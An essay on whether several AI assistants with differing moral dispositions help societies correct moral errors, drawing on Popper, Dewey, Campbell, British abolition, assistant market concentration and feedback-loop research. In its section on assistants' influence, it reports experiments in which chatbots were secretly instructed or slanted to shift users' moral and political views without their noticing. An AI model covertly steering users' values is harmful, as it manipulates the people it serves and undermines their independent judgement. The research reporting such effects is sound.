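# Can a variety of AI models with different values help society find and correct its moral errors?

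## How open societies correct moral errors, and where AI models come in

Piecemeal reform means improving a society through limited changes, so that people can observe the results and undo changes that turn out badly. The philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) made the best-known case for it in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) and *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). John Dewey and other American pragmatists had earlier reached much the same conclusion by different reasoning. In their view, a society finds its mistakes, including moral ones, roughly as scientists do in a laboratory: someone tries something, others examine the results, and if it fails, people try something else.

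Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now have a part in this. People ask them whether to report a colleague, what a grown child owes an ageing parent, or whether a law is fair. Each model has a moral disposition, a stable tendency to favour some values over others in what it says, advises, refuses or does. If the dispositions of rival models differ, a society might compare them and learn something about its own values. But the differences may be trivial, nobody may look at them, or a more profitable disposition may win out over a better one. Showing that models differ is therefore only the first step in showing that people learn from the differences.

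### Piecemeal and utopian engineering

By "social engineering", Popper meant the deliberate design of institutions, and he distinguished two kinds. Utopian engineers design an ideal society and rebuild everything to match it, while piecemeal engineers look for the worst evils in existing society and try to remove them one at a time. *The Open Society as an Enemy* (Alexander, 2024) quotes Popper's examples of modest plans for piecemeal reform, such as health and unemployment insurance, arbitration courts, budgets to counter a depression, and educational reform. Popper thought such work could proceed democratically because people who would never agree on an ideal society can often agree that their neighbours' hunger is bad.

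The main argument against the utopian is that when many things change at once, it is hard to learn which change caused which result. Suppose a government replaces the tax system, the courts and the schools in one year, and five years later crime has doubled. Any of the three changes could be responsible, or some combination, or something that would have happened anyway, and no region was left unchanged for comparison. The piecemeal engineer changes one thing at a time. Econlib quotes Popper's description of this engineer as going step by step, "carefully comparing the results expected with the results achieved".

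Popper also wrote that we "cannot possess" the knowledge needed to plan a whole society, because nobody has enough experience of such planning. Alexander objects that people can gain experience by trying. Alexander still ends up near Popper's conclusion, because the Soviet Union tried repeatedly and in great detail. Its planners used forecasts of the death rate to tell undertakers how many coffins to make. If the plan called for 1,000 and only 800 people died, the undertakers still made all 1,000, because the plan didn't let them use local judgement to adjust the number. If Alexander is right, the limit on what planners can know is shown by history, not logic, and better instruments might shift it.

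The utopian engineer also has a reason to silence critics, even with the best intentions. Rebuilding a society takes generations, and many people complain because it makes their lives worse in the meantime. A government that stopped for every complaint would never finish, so it comes to treat complaints as obstruction and needs the power to suppress them. This is why Popper says that a blueprint for the whole society "demands a strong centralized rule of a few", a remark that an early review, *The Politics of Democracy*, singles out. In *The Poverty of Historicism*, he adds that suppressing criticism ruins the experiment as well as people's freedom. Once people are afraid to say that the new housing is unliveable, the planners have no way to find out. And since the work outlasts the people who started it, the next ruler may want a different ideal and start undoing what the last one built.

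Baruch writes that, on Popper's view of how a society should use knowledge, a government may act on a scientific theory provided it can return to its earlier policy if experience refutes the theory. A town that tries a new school timetable for a year can go back to the old one, which its teachers still remember how to run, but a country that has dissolved its courts has nothing to go back to. Afisi (2020), in *Re-echoing the Conservatism in Karl Popper's Piecemeal Engineering*, stresses that Popper asked for caution in action but prized boldness in theory.

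Alexander's main objection is that small steps can leave a society stuck. He borrows an image from the evolutionary biologist Sewall Wright, in which all possible sets of policies form a landscape and height represents how well a society does. A reformer who accepts only changes that bring an immediate improvement will climb the nearest hill and stop at the top, even if there is a much higher hill across the valley. Alexander would rather tackle intertwined problems together and accept some losses along the way, and he cites Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal and the reforms of Clement Attlee's post-war government. His objection seems right for a single reformer but has less force when many reformers start from different places. Some of them may already be on higher ground where the others can see them, though the others may not be able to reach it. A variety of AI models might be worth having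 for the same reason, since they could provide starting points that no single developer's cautious revisions would reach.

### Mill, Dewey and Campbell on experiment

John Stuart Mill argued for variety in *On Liberty* (1859). Since people are fallible, he wrote, there should be "different experiments of living", so long as nobody injures others, and people should test the worth of each way of life in practice. Part of his reason was that someone who has known only one custom cannot tell which parts of it a good life needs and which are mere habit, at least until a neighbour lives differently. He also thought state schools should exist, if at all, as "one among many competing experiments", because a government that taught everybody would mould everybody alike. An AI assistant that answered most of a country's moral questions would raise the same worry, though how close any assistant comes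 to that depends on its market share.

Dewey says more than Mill about how onlookers should judge an experiment once it has run. In *The Quest for Certainty* (1929) he proposed that people treat their beliefs about what is good as hypotheses, which they test and revise by acting on them. For example, the belief that children should obey without question implies something about the adults they become and what life is like in their homes, and the results can disappoint parents who held that belief. Those parents may then give up the aim itself, whereas Popper's engineer would only look for a better means to it. In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927) Dewey observed that the wearer of a shoe knows best where it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to mend it. Similarly, a study of a moral rule misses most of the evidence if it leaves out the people living under it.

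In a 1960 paper on creative thought, the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that every process by which knowledge grows needs three things: a source of variations, a consistent way of selecting among them, and a means of preserving and copying those selected. He called the variation "blind" because whoever produces it does not know beforehand which attempt will succeed. Campbell recognised that preservation and variation work against each other. A system stops producing anything new if it copies its successes perfectly, but it loses what it has learned if it changes everything all the time.

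Campbell carried this into politics in *Reforms as Experiments* (1969). After Connecticut cracked down on speeding, road deaths fell from 324 in 1955 to 284 in 1956, and the governor credited his policy with saving the 40 lives. Campbell pointed out that 1955 had been an unusually bad year, so deaths would probably have fallen somewhat without the crackdown. Measuring the policy's effect meant looking at a longer run of years and at neighbouring states that had not adopted it. He explained that officials avoid such checks because an administrator who has promised that a reform will work cannot risk finding out that it doesn't. He advised politicians to commit themselves to the seriousness of a problem and to trying another remedy if the present one fails.

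### The four steps

Gladish's *The Society Most Conducive to Problem Solving* describes a similar sequence, drawing on Bryan Magee's summary of Popper. A society should let people put forward differing proposals and then criticise them, and there must then be a real possibility of change. Adding Campbell's retention gives four steps, each with a condition. They apply to AI models as follows.

| Step | What happens | Condition |
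|---|---|---|
| Variation | People use models whose moral dispositions differ | The differences are real, and some of them fall where the prevailing view is mistaken |
| Comparison | Observers see what the different dispositions lead to | They can trace results to the disposition, and those affected can report them |
| Selection | Users, firms, critics or governments make some dispositions more common | The pressure follows moral results and not some poor stand-in for them |
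| Retention | Developers keep a correction in later models, and others take it up | The correction lasts but stays open to later challenge |

If any one step fails, the learning stops. If ten models all ignore the same group of people, for example, they share an error that an observer cannot find by comparing them. It is also easy to underrate how much depends on selection favouring the right thing. Alexander retells Nikita Khrushchev's 1957 complaint that Soviet chandeliers had grown so heavy that they threatened to pull down the ceilings. Planners counted a factory as more successful the more raw material it used, so although chandeliers varied and selection was strong, it favoured the heavier ones.

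### British abolition as a case of moral learning

In *Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress* (2014), the pragmatist philosopher Elizabeth Anderson treats the British abolition of slavery as a case of moral learning. In her view, people who hold power over others and never have to answer to them tend to mistake their own convenience for what is right. Moral argument among themselves seldom corrects this bias, because they all share it. She argues that contention can help, by which she means all the ways people press claims against those who wrong them, from petitions and boycotts to revolt.

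The campaign against the British slave trade went through all four steps, with long stoppages. Quakers provided some early variation. During the eighteenth century their meetings in Pennsylvania and England began to expel members who dealt in slaves, so the public could see devout and prosperous merchants doing without the trade. Thomas Clarkson, the campaign's chief researcher, found from ships' muster rolls that the slave trade killed British sailors at a far higher rate than other trades did, though its defenders had said it trained sailors for the navy. In 1789 Olaudah Equiano, who had been enslaved, published an account of what the trade did to the people in the hold. By 1792 about 390,000 people had signed petitions against the trade, and many households had given up West Indian sugar.

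People with political power then blocked selection. In 1791 the House of Commons voted down a bill to end the slave trade, by 163 to 88. A year later the Commons accepted gradual abolition, but the House of Lords let the matter lapse. Men with West Indian property sat in both houses, while most of the petitioners had no vote. The government, frightened by the French Revolution, soon restricted political meetings of every kind. Comparison was also limited, because colonial courts generally refused to let enslaved people testify against whites, which excluded the witnesses who knew most. Parliament ended the trade only in 1807. Slavery itself lasted until the Act of 1833, which followed a rising by tens of thousands of enslaved people in Jamaica and a reform of Parliament that deprived the planters' allies of some of their seats.

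The Act happened to create a comparison that Campbell would have liked. Most colonies put freed people into "apprenticeship", which forced them to work for their former owners for several more years. Antigua freed everybody at once in August 1834. Planters elsewhere had predicted disorder. James Thome and Horace Kimball toured Antigua, Barbados and Jamaica for the American Anti-Slavery Society in 1837, and reported that Antigua was calm and that apprenticeship caused constant conflict. They were partisans, but anyone could check whether Antigua had collapsed, and it had not. The colonies ended apprenticeship in 1838, earlier than the Act required.

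Retention was more uneven. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1848, but by then British planters had begun to bring in indentured labourers from India, under conditions that critics compared to slavery. People also disagreed about what the results of emancipation meant. When Jamaica's sugar output fell afterwards, planters called the experiment a failure, but many of the families who had left the estates to farm their own plots had reason to see the fall as a success.

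Historians dispute how much of this was moral learning. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain turned against slavery once the sugar islands were no longer profitable, and Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that they were still profitable when Parliament ended the trade. If Williams is right, abolition owed much to economic interest, but the campaigners' evidence had still exposed falsehoods that the trade's defenders relied on. The votes of 1791 and 1792 show that exposing falsehoods can achieve little while the people who profit from an error also decide whether to correct it.

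### What counts as a moral error

A moral error here means a value or priority that people would have reason to revise if they knew its effects and the objections of those it affects. People can accept this definition whatever they think makes moral claims true, and even if they think nothing does. Moral realists, who think there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinion, can treat the effects and objections as evidence about those facts. Anti-realists, who think morality depends on human attitudes or agreements, can say that people's own deeper commitments support the revision once they know more. Both can say that defenders of the slave trade were wrong, and that a majority can be wrong too.

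Moral realists say that a consistently cruel person still has reason to change, even if that person knows all the effects of the cruelty, has heard all the objections and does not mind. Many anti-realists deny this. A theory of reform can set this case aside for most purposes, because societies mostly defend their bad practices with factual claims and with principles that they apply unevenly.

A more serious difficulty is that values have no neutral test. One can test a vaccine policy by counting infections, but any measure of a value's success already contains values. Popper's own philosophy makes the problem harder, because he held that no statement of fact entails a norm. On his view, equality before the law is a demand people make, not something they discover. *Politics between philosophy and polemics* (Cornelissen, 2014) argues that Popper's engineer can therefore show rationally which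 means serve an end, but that his scientific method cannot justify the choice of ends. Popper denied that this made ends arbitrary. He said that people create norms, can judge and improve them, and are responsible for them. Cornelissen answers that this denial needs a broader idea of reason than Popper's theory of science provides, and that without one Popper's politics moves towards "decisionism", the view that in the end one simply decides.

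The objection also applies to AI models. One assistant might tell a dying patient the odds plainly, while another softens them unless the patient asks. Researchers could measure anxiety, trust, regret among relatives and the quality of later decisions. But to reach an overall verdict from these measurements, they would have to decide how much honesty matters relative to comfort, which is what the two assistants differ on.

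Pragmatists reply that nobody needs a test that is neutral about everything. People can often examine a particular view without one. A person may favour the softer answer because they believe patients do not want to hear the odds, and patients can say whether that is true. Someone who values comfort above all may change their mind after meeting families who never said goodbye because they thought there was time. In each case people use some of their values to examine another, and they can examine those values later. Popper similarly argued in a 1961 addendum that people can criticise and improve standards without a criterion that settles which one is right.

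The reply works best where a moral view relies on claims about consequences, as the defence of the slave trade did. It works less well for questions like the moral standing of animals, where two people may agree about every measurable effect and still weigh the suffering differently. In such cases, comparison can show exactly what the parties disagree about, but it cannot settle what a hospital or a legislature does in the meantime. That is normally decided by a vote or a compromise, and it is important that the losing side can reopen the question.

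### How a model gets its moral dispositions

A language model acquires its values in stages, and its developer can intervene at each one. In the first stage, pretraining, a program adjusts the model's billions of numerical parameters until the model predicts the next piece of text well across a vast body of writing. That writing includes nearly every moral view that people have written down, though some views appear far more often than others. After pretraining, a model can continue a racist pamphlet about as easily as a sermon, and it has only weak tendencies of its own.

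Preference training narrows it. Raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better. A second model then learns to give each answer a score, r, that accounts for their choices, usually by a formula under which the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If two answers have equal scores, a rater is equally likely to prefer either one, while a two-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer about an 88 per cent chance of being preferred. Further training makes the model more likely to give high-scoring answers, which reflect the raters' preferences about both manners and morals. The group of raters can be small. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, Ouyang, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) report that OpenAI used about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another on roughly 73 per cent of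 comparisons. They disagreed on the rest, but the single score given to each answer hid those disagreements.

Developers increasingly write down how they want their models to behave. A published document of this kind is called a model specification, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. Human raters can use it as a guide, or another model can apply it. In *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath, Kundu and colleagues, 2022), a model replaced human raters in judging which answers were less harmful, using a list of written principles. Publishing the specification also lets outsiders check a model's behavior against it. The last influence on a model's behavior is the system prompt, a block of instructions that the developer, or a business that builds on the model, places before the user's conversation. It can tell the model to avoid a subject or take a side, and rewriting it takes minutes and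 requires no training.

Most people use a model that runs on computers its developer controls. When the developer changes the model's parameters or system prompt, every user's next conversation runs on the new version, except during staged releases or when users can still choose an older version that the developer keeps available for a time. An update can therefore change the advice that millions of people get on the same afternoon. Medical opinion changes more slowly, doctor by doctor over years, so people can compare the patients of doctors who have changed their minds with the patients of those who haven't.

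A model update doesn't fit neatly into either of Popper's two categories. It looks piecemeal because it is small and easy for the developer to reverse. But it also reaches everyone at once, leaving no unchanged group to show what the change did, which was his complaint about the utopians. A developer can keep such a group by giving a random share of users the old version, but it may not publish the results. Everyone else can compare the updated model with one from another developer that did not change that week, or with an open-weight model that people have downloaded and run themselves, which stays the same until they alter it. These are the nearest equivalents to Campbell's neighbouring states.

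## What is lost when one or two assistants serve nearly everyone

A rival's model can serve as a comparison only if enough people use it. Two counts from late 2026 differ widely on how many assistants people use, so the number is hard to establish.

### How concentrated use is

The analytics firm Similarweb estimated that ChatGPT received 56.4 per cent of web visits to AI assistants in September 2026, Google's Gemini 25.0 per cent and Anthropic's Claude 9.6 per cent, Infobae reported. The marketing agency Graphite counted mobile apps as well as websites from July to September and put ChatGPT's share at 81.4 per cent and every rival below 10 per cent, as the Russian outlet iXBT reported in *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов*.

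The Herfindahl–Hirschman index turns a list of shares like these into one number. One squares each assistant's percentage share and adds up the squares, so a single assistant with the whole market gives 10,000 and ten equal ones give 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized assistants that would produce the same concentration. For web visits the sum is

56.4² + 25.0² + 9.6² + 3.4² + 2.3² + 1.5² + 0.9² ≈ 3,918.

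| | Web visits, September 2026 (%) | Web visits and app sessions, July to September 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 56.4 | 81.4 |
| Gemini | 25.0 | 5.0 |
| Claude | 9.6 | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Grok | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Copilot | 1.5 | not counted |
| Perplexity | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Index | about 3,900 | about 6,700 |
| Equivalent number of equal assistants | 2.6 | 1.5 |

For comparison, the merger guidelines that US antitrust agencies issued in 2023 treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

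Both counts rest on Similarweb's estimates. Search Engine Journal's *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison* explains that Graphite added together Similarweb's figures for app sessions and web visits, and left out desktop apps for lack of reliable data. Most people use assistants on their phones, so a count of browser visits misses most of their use. But the method notes to an earlier edition, Graphite's *AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think*, explain that a web visit ends after thirty minutes without activity, while an app session is a period of actual use. Someone who glances at an app six times in half an hour may therefore be counted six times, while a browser user would be counted once. Graphite could check Similarweb's web data against clients' own records, but could not check the app data. Both firms also have a commercial interest, since Graphite advises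 companies on how to appear in AI answers and Similarweb sells the data.

The figure for Gemini looks too low. Five per cent of 76 billion monthly sessions is about 3.8 billion, and Google says that the Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in August, according to Clubic's *ChatGPT représente désormais 95 % du trafic envoyé par les IA aux sites*. That would be about four sessions a month for each Gemini user, against roughly fifty for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. People who have Gemini on their phones may rarely open it, or the count may have missed many of their sessions. Neither count includes AI Mode, the conversational version of Google's search engine, which had over a billion monthly users in May 2026, according to Google.

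Other measures suggest less concentration, at least in the United States, which supplies under a tenth of Graphite's sessions. The app-tracking firm Apptopia put ChatGPT's share of daily users of AI apps at 30.7 per cent in September, down from 41.8 per cent in January, according to Big Technology's *The Key Anthropic Numbers You Need To Know Ahead Of Its IPO*. The research firm Comscore, which counts prompts from a panel of volunteers, put the June shares at 50 per cent for ChatGPT, 30 for Gemini and 11 for Claude, according to Digiday's *Comscore data shows how AI discovery is splintering beyond ChatGPT* (2026). Those shares give a concentration index of about 3,500 to 3,600, equivalent to 2.8 assistants of equal size. ChatGPT has lost share over the past year on all these measures. The world probably has the equivalent of between one and a half and three assistants, though none of the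 figures separate moral questions from other requests, such as those for recipes or computer code.

Shares also don't show whether the same person uses more than one assistant. According to Apptopia data published by Kantrowitz (2026) in *New Data*, 20 per cent of chatbot users were using at least two apps at the end of 2025, up from 5 per cent two years earlier. Big Technology reports similar Apptopia figures for autumn 2026, with more than 80 per cent actively using just one chatbot and another 10 per cent using two. The marketing agency Salience reports that ChatGPT has 494 million users, Gemini 310 million and Claude 86 million, and that only 29 million people use all three.

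Even people who use more than one assistant may not compare their answers, because they may use each for different tasks. *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, an analysis by the OECD's AI policy team, found that visitors to Claude's site were unusually likely to visit sites for programmers, while ChatGPT's visitors leaned towards YouTube and Instagram. A woman who writes code with Claude and asks ChatGPT about her father's care has not compared their advice about her father. But not everyone needs to compare. A few thousand people who put the same question to several assistants and publish the answers could inform everybody else, as long as there are still several assistants to compare.

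### What assistants do to users' moral and political views

Relying on one or two assistants matters more if they can change people's views of right and wrong. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of this, though a small one. Fifty-three people recruited at the University of Hong Kong, with an average age of 23, rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to lower their rating if it was above five and raise it if it was below. They discussed four others with a chatbot that avoided discussing whether the act was wrong.

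The average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the chatbot argued for leniency, and was 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 after it argued for strictness, and then to 4.7, though this result comes from only 26 people. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, which suggests they hadn't noticed that one was trying to sway them.

The effects look very large when Teng and colleagues compare ratings before and after, with Cohen's d (a difference measured in standard deviations) as high as 2, but much smaller when they compare the pushing chatbot with the neutral one, at 0.18 immediately and 0.41 after two weeks. The second comparison is the better guide. The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift there anyway when people give them a second time. The neutral cases started near the middle, so they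 would not show this drift. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation, but the study had 53 people and needs repeating with more.

Most assistants have no instructions to change anyone's mind. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested whether talking to them changes people's views anyway. The study randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to talk to one of six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. Three quarters discussed policy proposals on subjects such as tax, voting and energy, and the rest talked about travel. After conversations averaging ten minutes, 44 per cent of those who had discussed policy said that their views had changed as a result. Individual answers on the American political questions moved by 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Some of that movement occurs simply because people answer the same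 question differently the second time, but the shifts were significantly larger than in the travel group. They were modest compared with those in earlier experiments where researchers told models to persuade.

Much of this influence may have been good. The researchers compared the shifts with those in deliberative polls, in which randomly chosen citizens read balanced material, question experts and argue with one another before answering again. Opinions tended to move in the same direction after talking to a model as after deliberating, and no such pattern appeared in the travel group. But deliberation had also brought people closer together, reducing the overall spread of opinions and narrowing the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points. After conversations with a model, in which people heard arguments but did not meet opponents who held them, the party gap was about the same.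 The overall spread grew slightly, though not clearly more than in the travel group.

Users may not know when an assistant has been deliberately slanted. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), chatbots argued about defence spending from a particular set of values without telling participants, and this shifted the participants' attitudes. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured both attitudes and political behaviour, including petition signing, and found that conversations with AI had sizable effects.

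Suspicion seems to be a partial defence against AI persuasion. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that a model persuades less when people think it is politically biased. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a general warning before the conversation also helped. In the defence-spending study, however, recognising the bias did not by itself make people less susceptible, and knowing more about AI helped only modestly. Teng and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a biased writing assistant changed people's attitudes even though the researchers had warned them about it. Someone who has only ever heard one assistant's answers also has less reason to be suspicious of them.

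### The Lock-in Hypothesis

Developers train new models partly on what users write and prefer, so an assistant that influences its users later learns from people it has influenced. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a mathematical model to study where this could lead. In the model, a group of people try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes observations that are noisy but right on average, and reports a belief to a shared assistant. The assistant combines everyone's beliefs and tells them the result. Each person then combines that result with their own evidence and reports an updated belief to the assistant.

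The trouble comes from counting the same evidence twice. Users treat the assistant as an independent source, although part of what it tells them is their own earlier opinion. The assistant then treats their increased confidence as new information. Let N be the number of people plus the assistant, λ₁ the weight the assistant gives each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives the assistant's. The group fails to reach the truth when

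(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

Suppose 100 people share an assistant that gives each of their beliefs a weight of 0.1, and each person gives the assistant's view a weight of 0.2. The product, 100 × 0.1 × 0.2, is 2, so confidence doubles with each round trip from the users to the assistant and back. After ten round trips, their initial confidence has grown about a thousandfold, while new observations still arrive at the same slow rate. The group's early errors then outweigh everything it observes later. If the product is below 1, the feedback fades and the group's beliefs come to depend mainly on the evidence.

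The paper's formula was not designed to compare one assistant with several, but it can be used that way. If the 100 people are split between two assistants that learn only from their own users, the product for each falls from 2 to 1, which is just low enough for both groups to find the truth. With more users, both groups could still go wrong, but they would usually settle on different answers, and anyone who looked at both would see that at least one was mistaken. Splitting the audience weakens the loop only if an assistant grows more confident as its audience grows. If it follows the average user regardless of how many users it has, the visible disagreement is the only gain, and that gain shrinks if rival developers train their models on much the same material.

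Qiu and colleagues simulated the loop with opinions instead of numbers by having a small language model play 100 people with views on contested questions, such as whether population decline is good for the young. The same model played an authority that summed up their views and reported back to them. On all four questions, the simulated people converged near one end of the range. Since a language model played everyone, the result may reflect how such models respond to an authority more than how people do.

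They also looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, which contains about 838,000 conversations that people had with OpenAI's models through another website over a year. They extracted the concepts users mentioned, kept those related to morality, politics or religion, and arranged them in a tree of related ideas. Diversity was high if two concepts picked at random were usually far apart in the tree. The researchers then checked whether the trend in diversity changed suddenly on the days when the site switched to a new version of a model. A gradual shift in who used the site would not cause a sudden change in the trend, so a sudden change on those days suggests the new version caused it.

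On their main measure, diversity turned downwards at all three switches they could examine. The rest of the evidence was mixed. Over the whole year, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of the older GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six versions of the analysis linked new releases to lower diversity, but only two were statistically significant. The researchers aren't certain why the drops occurred and describe the evidence as preliminary. The measurement also doesn't fully match the hypothesis, because the tree records which subjects people raise, not what they think about them. A society could talk about fewer moral subjects and still disagree about those as much as ever.

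### Losing the comparison group and the judges

Suppose one assistant serves nearly everyone, and an update makes it slightly more likely to advise adult children to put their careers before caring for their parents. Over the next five years, more old people live alone. The cause might be the update, house prices or a change in pensions, but it would be hard to tell which, because no group was left out of the update to show what would have happened without it. Popper made a similar argument against remaking a whole society at once.

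People who don't use assistants are a poor comparison group for those who do. According to the OECD team, over half of people aged 25 to 34 in the countries it covers used a chatbot in February 2026, against about 8 per cent of those aged 65 and over. A researcher who compared users with non-users would mostly be comparing young people with old people. Users of rival assistants are more like each other in age and habits, though they may still differ in ways that led them to choose different assistants.

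The assistant also influences the people who would have to judge it. Suppose a ministry asks the public whether the growing number of old people living alone is a problem. Many respondents will have discussed their own parents' care with the assistant, and so will the journalists and civil servants who interpret the replies. If it has persuaded them that a career normally comes first, they will see less of a problem. They will sincerely report that the advice was good, because the assistant helped form the standard they judge it by.

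Every teacher and every persuasive book changes its audience in this way too. But when a book misleads its readers, plenty of people who haven't read it can still tell them they have gone wrong. A dominant assistant leaves fewer of these people, though it does leave some. It might persuade a man that his mother's loneliness is an acceptable trade-off, but it can't easily talk her out of being lonely, and at her age she is unlikely to use an assistant herself. Her difficulty is that the people she could complain to have already heard the case against her.

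The experiments support a mild version of this argument. Hewitt and colleagues measured moderate shifts, in a direction that informed citizens might have moved anyway. Such an effect would have to build up over years of ordinary use, and nobody has yet followed people's moral views for that long.

### Trials inside one firm

A dominant developer could reply that it doesn't need rivals to have a comparison group, because it can keep a random share of its own users on the old version. This is better than comparing two companies' customers, because random assignment makes the groups similar, whereas one company may have more programmers and the other more teenagers. The developer also has enough users to detect small effects. With half a million people in each group, a trial would probably detect a change from 50 per cent to 50.3 per cent in the share of users who go ahead with reporting a colleague,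 for example. Qiu and colleagues say that developers are well placed to run such trials, and propose them as the way to settle whether the feedback loop exists.

The same developer could then correct its advice to everyone at once. An assistant with over a billion users could stop giving a piece of bad advice within days. If a dozen developers' assistants gave the same advice, each developer would have to accept that it was bad, and some might refuse.

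The developer could repair much of the loss by running the right trials and publishing the results. But it chooses what to measure, and it may prefer to measure subscription renewals. Campbell observed that officials avoid testing reforms they have already praised, and the developer has the same motive. A court or legislature could order it to publish, but would need to know which trials to ask about. Qiu and colleagues suggest a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for randomly chosen volunteers, which would let a university run an experiment without the developer's help.

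Customs are also hard to test with randomised trials, because their effects depend on what other people do. Suppose an assistant starts advising people to criticise their colleagues bluntly. In a trial that covers one user in a hundred, the few who follow the advice offend their colleagues, and the trial looks like a failure. If everybody followed it, bluntness might become normal and people might like it, or it might make whole offices miserable, and a developer couldn't learn from the small trial which would happen. Giving the new version to whole towns or workplaces could tell the developer more, but it would take much more work and leave far fewer groups to compare.

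The dominant firm's trials are also limited to the versions its own staff propose, so a value that nobody there has thought to question will be the same in both groups. A rival with different founders, or in a different country, may try something that the dominant firm's staff would have dismissed. The ability to correct everyone's assistant quickly doesn't help with an error that nobody has noticed, and it would spread the next mistake just as fast.

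### Books, churches, schools and other people

It is easy to exaggerate how much AI assistants shape people's moral views. The OECD team estimates that 28 per cent of people in the 37 countries it covers used ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini through a browser in January 2026, and that an average visit lasted about five and a half minutes. These figures exclude the apps, but even heavy users have parents, friends, colleagues and perhaps a congregation. The moral variety that produced the campaign against the slave trade came from Quaker meetings, and chatbots do not prevent such groups from meeting.

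This seems to be the best answer to the stronger forms of the worry. It works better for public disputes, such as abortion or immigration, where people can hardly avoid hearing the other side, than for private questions, such as whether to lend a cousin money again or how much of an affair to confess. People might once have taken these questions to a sister or a priest. If they now ask an assistant and don't mention the question to anyone else, nobody they know has a chance to disagree.

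The other sources may also become less independent, because the people who produce them may use the same assistants. *U.S. chatbot use passes 50 percent* reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults, taken in February 2026, in which 44 per cent used ChatGPT and 24 per cent used Gemini. Among those with jobs, 38 per cent used chatbots for work, and they may include teachers, ministers and newspaper columnists. A parishioner who checks an assistant's advice against Sunday's sermon learns less than she thinks if the minister drafted the sermon with the same assistant. An old book is safer in this respect because its text is already fixed.

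In Qiu and colleagues' model, however, an old book adds evidence only at a steady rate. If the loop between users and assistant is strong enough, it multiplies their confidence at every turn and eventually outweighs the book. The book helps if reading it makes people trust the assistant less, because that lowers λ₂ and can bring the product back below 1. On this view, schools and churches can contribute some reluctance to take the assistant's word for things, as well as different opinions.

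### Is one shared system easier to improve?

Researchers have argued over a similar question about hiring. They use "algorithmic monoculture" to mean that every firm ranks applicants with the same algorithm. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that this can leave everyone worse off even when the shared algorithm is better than the ones it replaces. Raghavan later co-wrote a partial defence of monoculture, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026).

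In the 2021 model, two firms hire one person each, and chance decides which firm goes first. For example, suppose there are three candidates, two good and one bad. Each firm has its own algorithm, which ranks the bad candidate first 20 per cent of the time, second 30 per cent and last 50 per cent. Either firm could instead use a shared algorithm, which ranks the bad candidate first only 5 per cent of the time, second 45 per cent and last 50 per cent.

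If both firms use the shared algorithm, they hire the two people at the top of one list, so one of them gets the bad candidate whenever that candidate isn't at the bottom, which is half the time. If they use their own algorithms, the firm that goes first makes the mistake 20 per cent of the time. When it doesn't, the other firm's separate list ranks the bad candidate above the remaining good one 35 per cent of the time. The chance that either firm hires the bad candidate is then

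0.20 + 0.80 × 0.35 = 0.48.

So the two firms together do slightly better with their own, worse algorithms, because the second firm adds a separate assessment. Yet each firm gains by switching to the shared algorithm, whatever the other does. If its rival keeps its own, switching cuts a firm's risk of hiring the bad candidate from 24 per cent to 13.5. If its rival has already switched, the risk still falls, from 26.6 per cent to 25. Both firms therefore have reason to switch, which leaves each with a 25 per cent risk instead of the 24 per cent it would face if both had kept their own.

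People choosing an assistant are in a similar position, since each has good reason to pick the one that seems best. Everyone benefits when several assistants are in use, but the person who uses a worse one gets worse help. Variety can therefore disappear without anyone making a mistake. This would explain why four fifths of users settle on one chatbot, although convenience explains it too.

Hedden and Raghavan accept that variety can bring in more information, but they think critics exaggerate the dangers of monoculture. Critics often object that an applicant whom a shared algorithm ranks low is shut out everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if 100 candidates apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without work however the firms rank them, so monoculture may change who is left out but not how many. They also think a single algorithm may make discrimination easier to find and remove, because the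 results follow directly from one ranking. With many algorithms, the results depend on how all the rankings interact and even on which firm hires first. And if several algorithms work better than one, averaging their scores in a single system could do at least as well, though they doubt this is practical.

The point about jobs does not carry over to moral advice, because there is no fixed number of good answers. If an assistant is wrong about what to tell the dying, everyone who asks it gets the wrong answer, and nobody else gets a better one in exchange. The point about detection carries over better. An auditor with only one system to examine can examine it thoroughly, and an error that a thousand critics are looking for in the same place may not last long. Still, while an auditor of hiring can compare how many women applied to a firm with how many it hired, an auditor of moral advice often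 has nothing so definite to count, and may need a different assistant's answer even to notice that there is a question.

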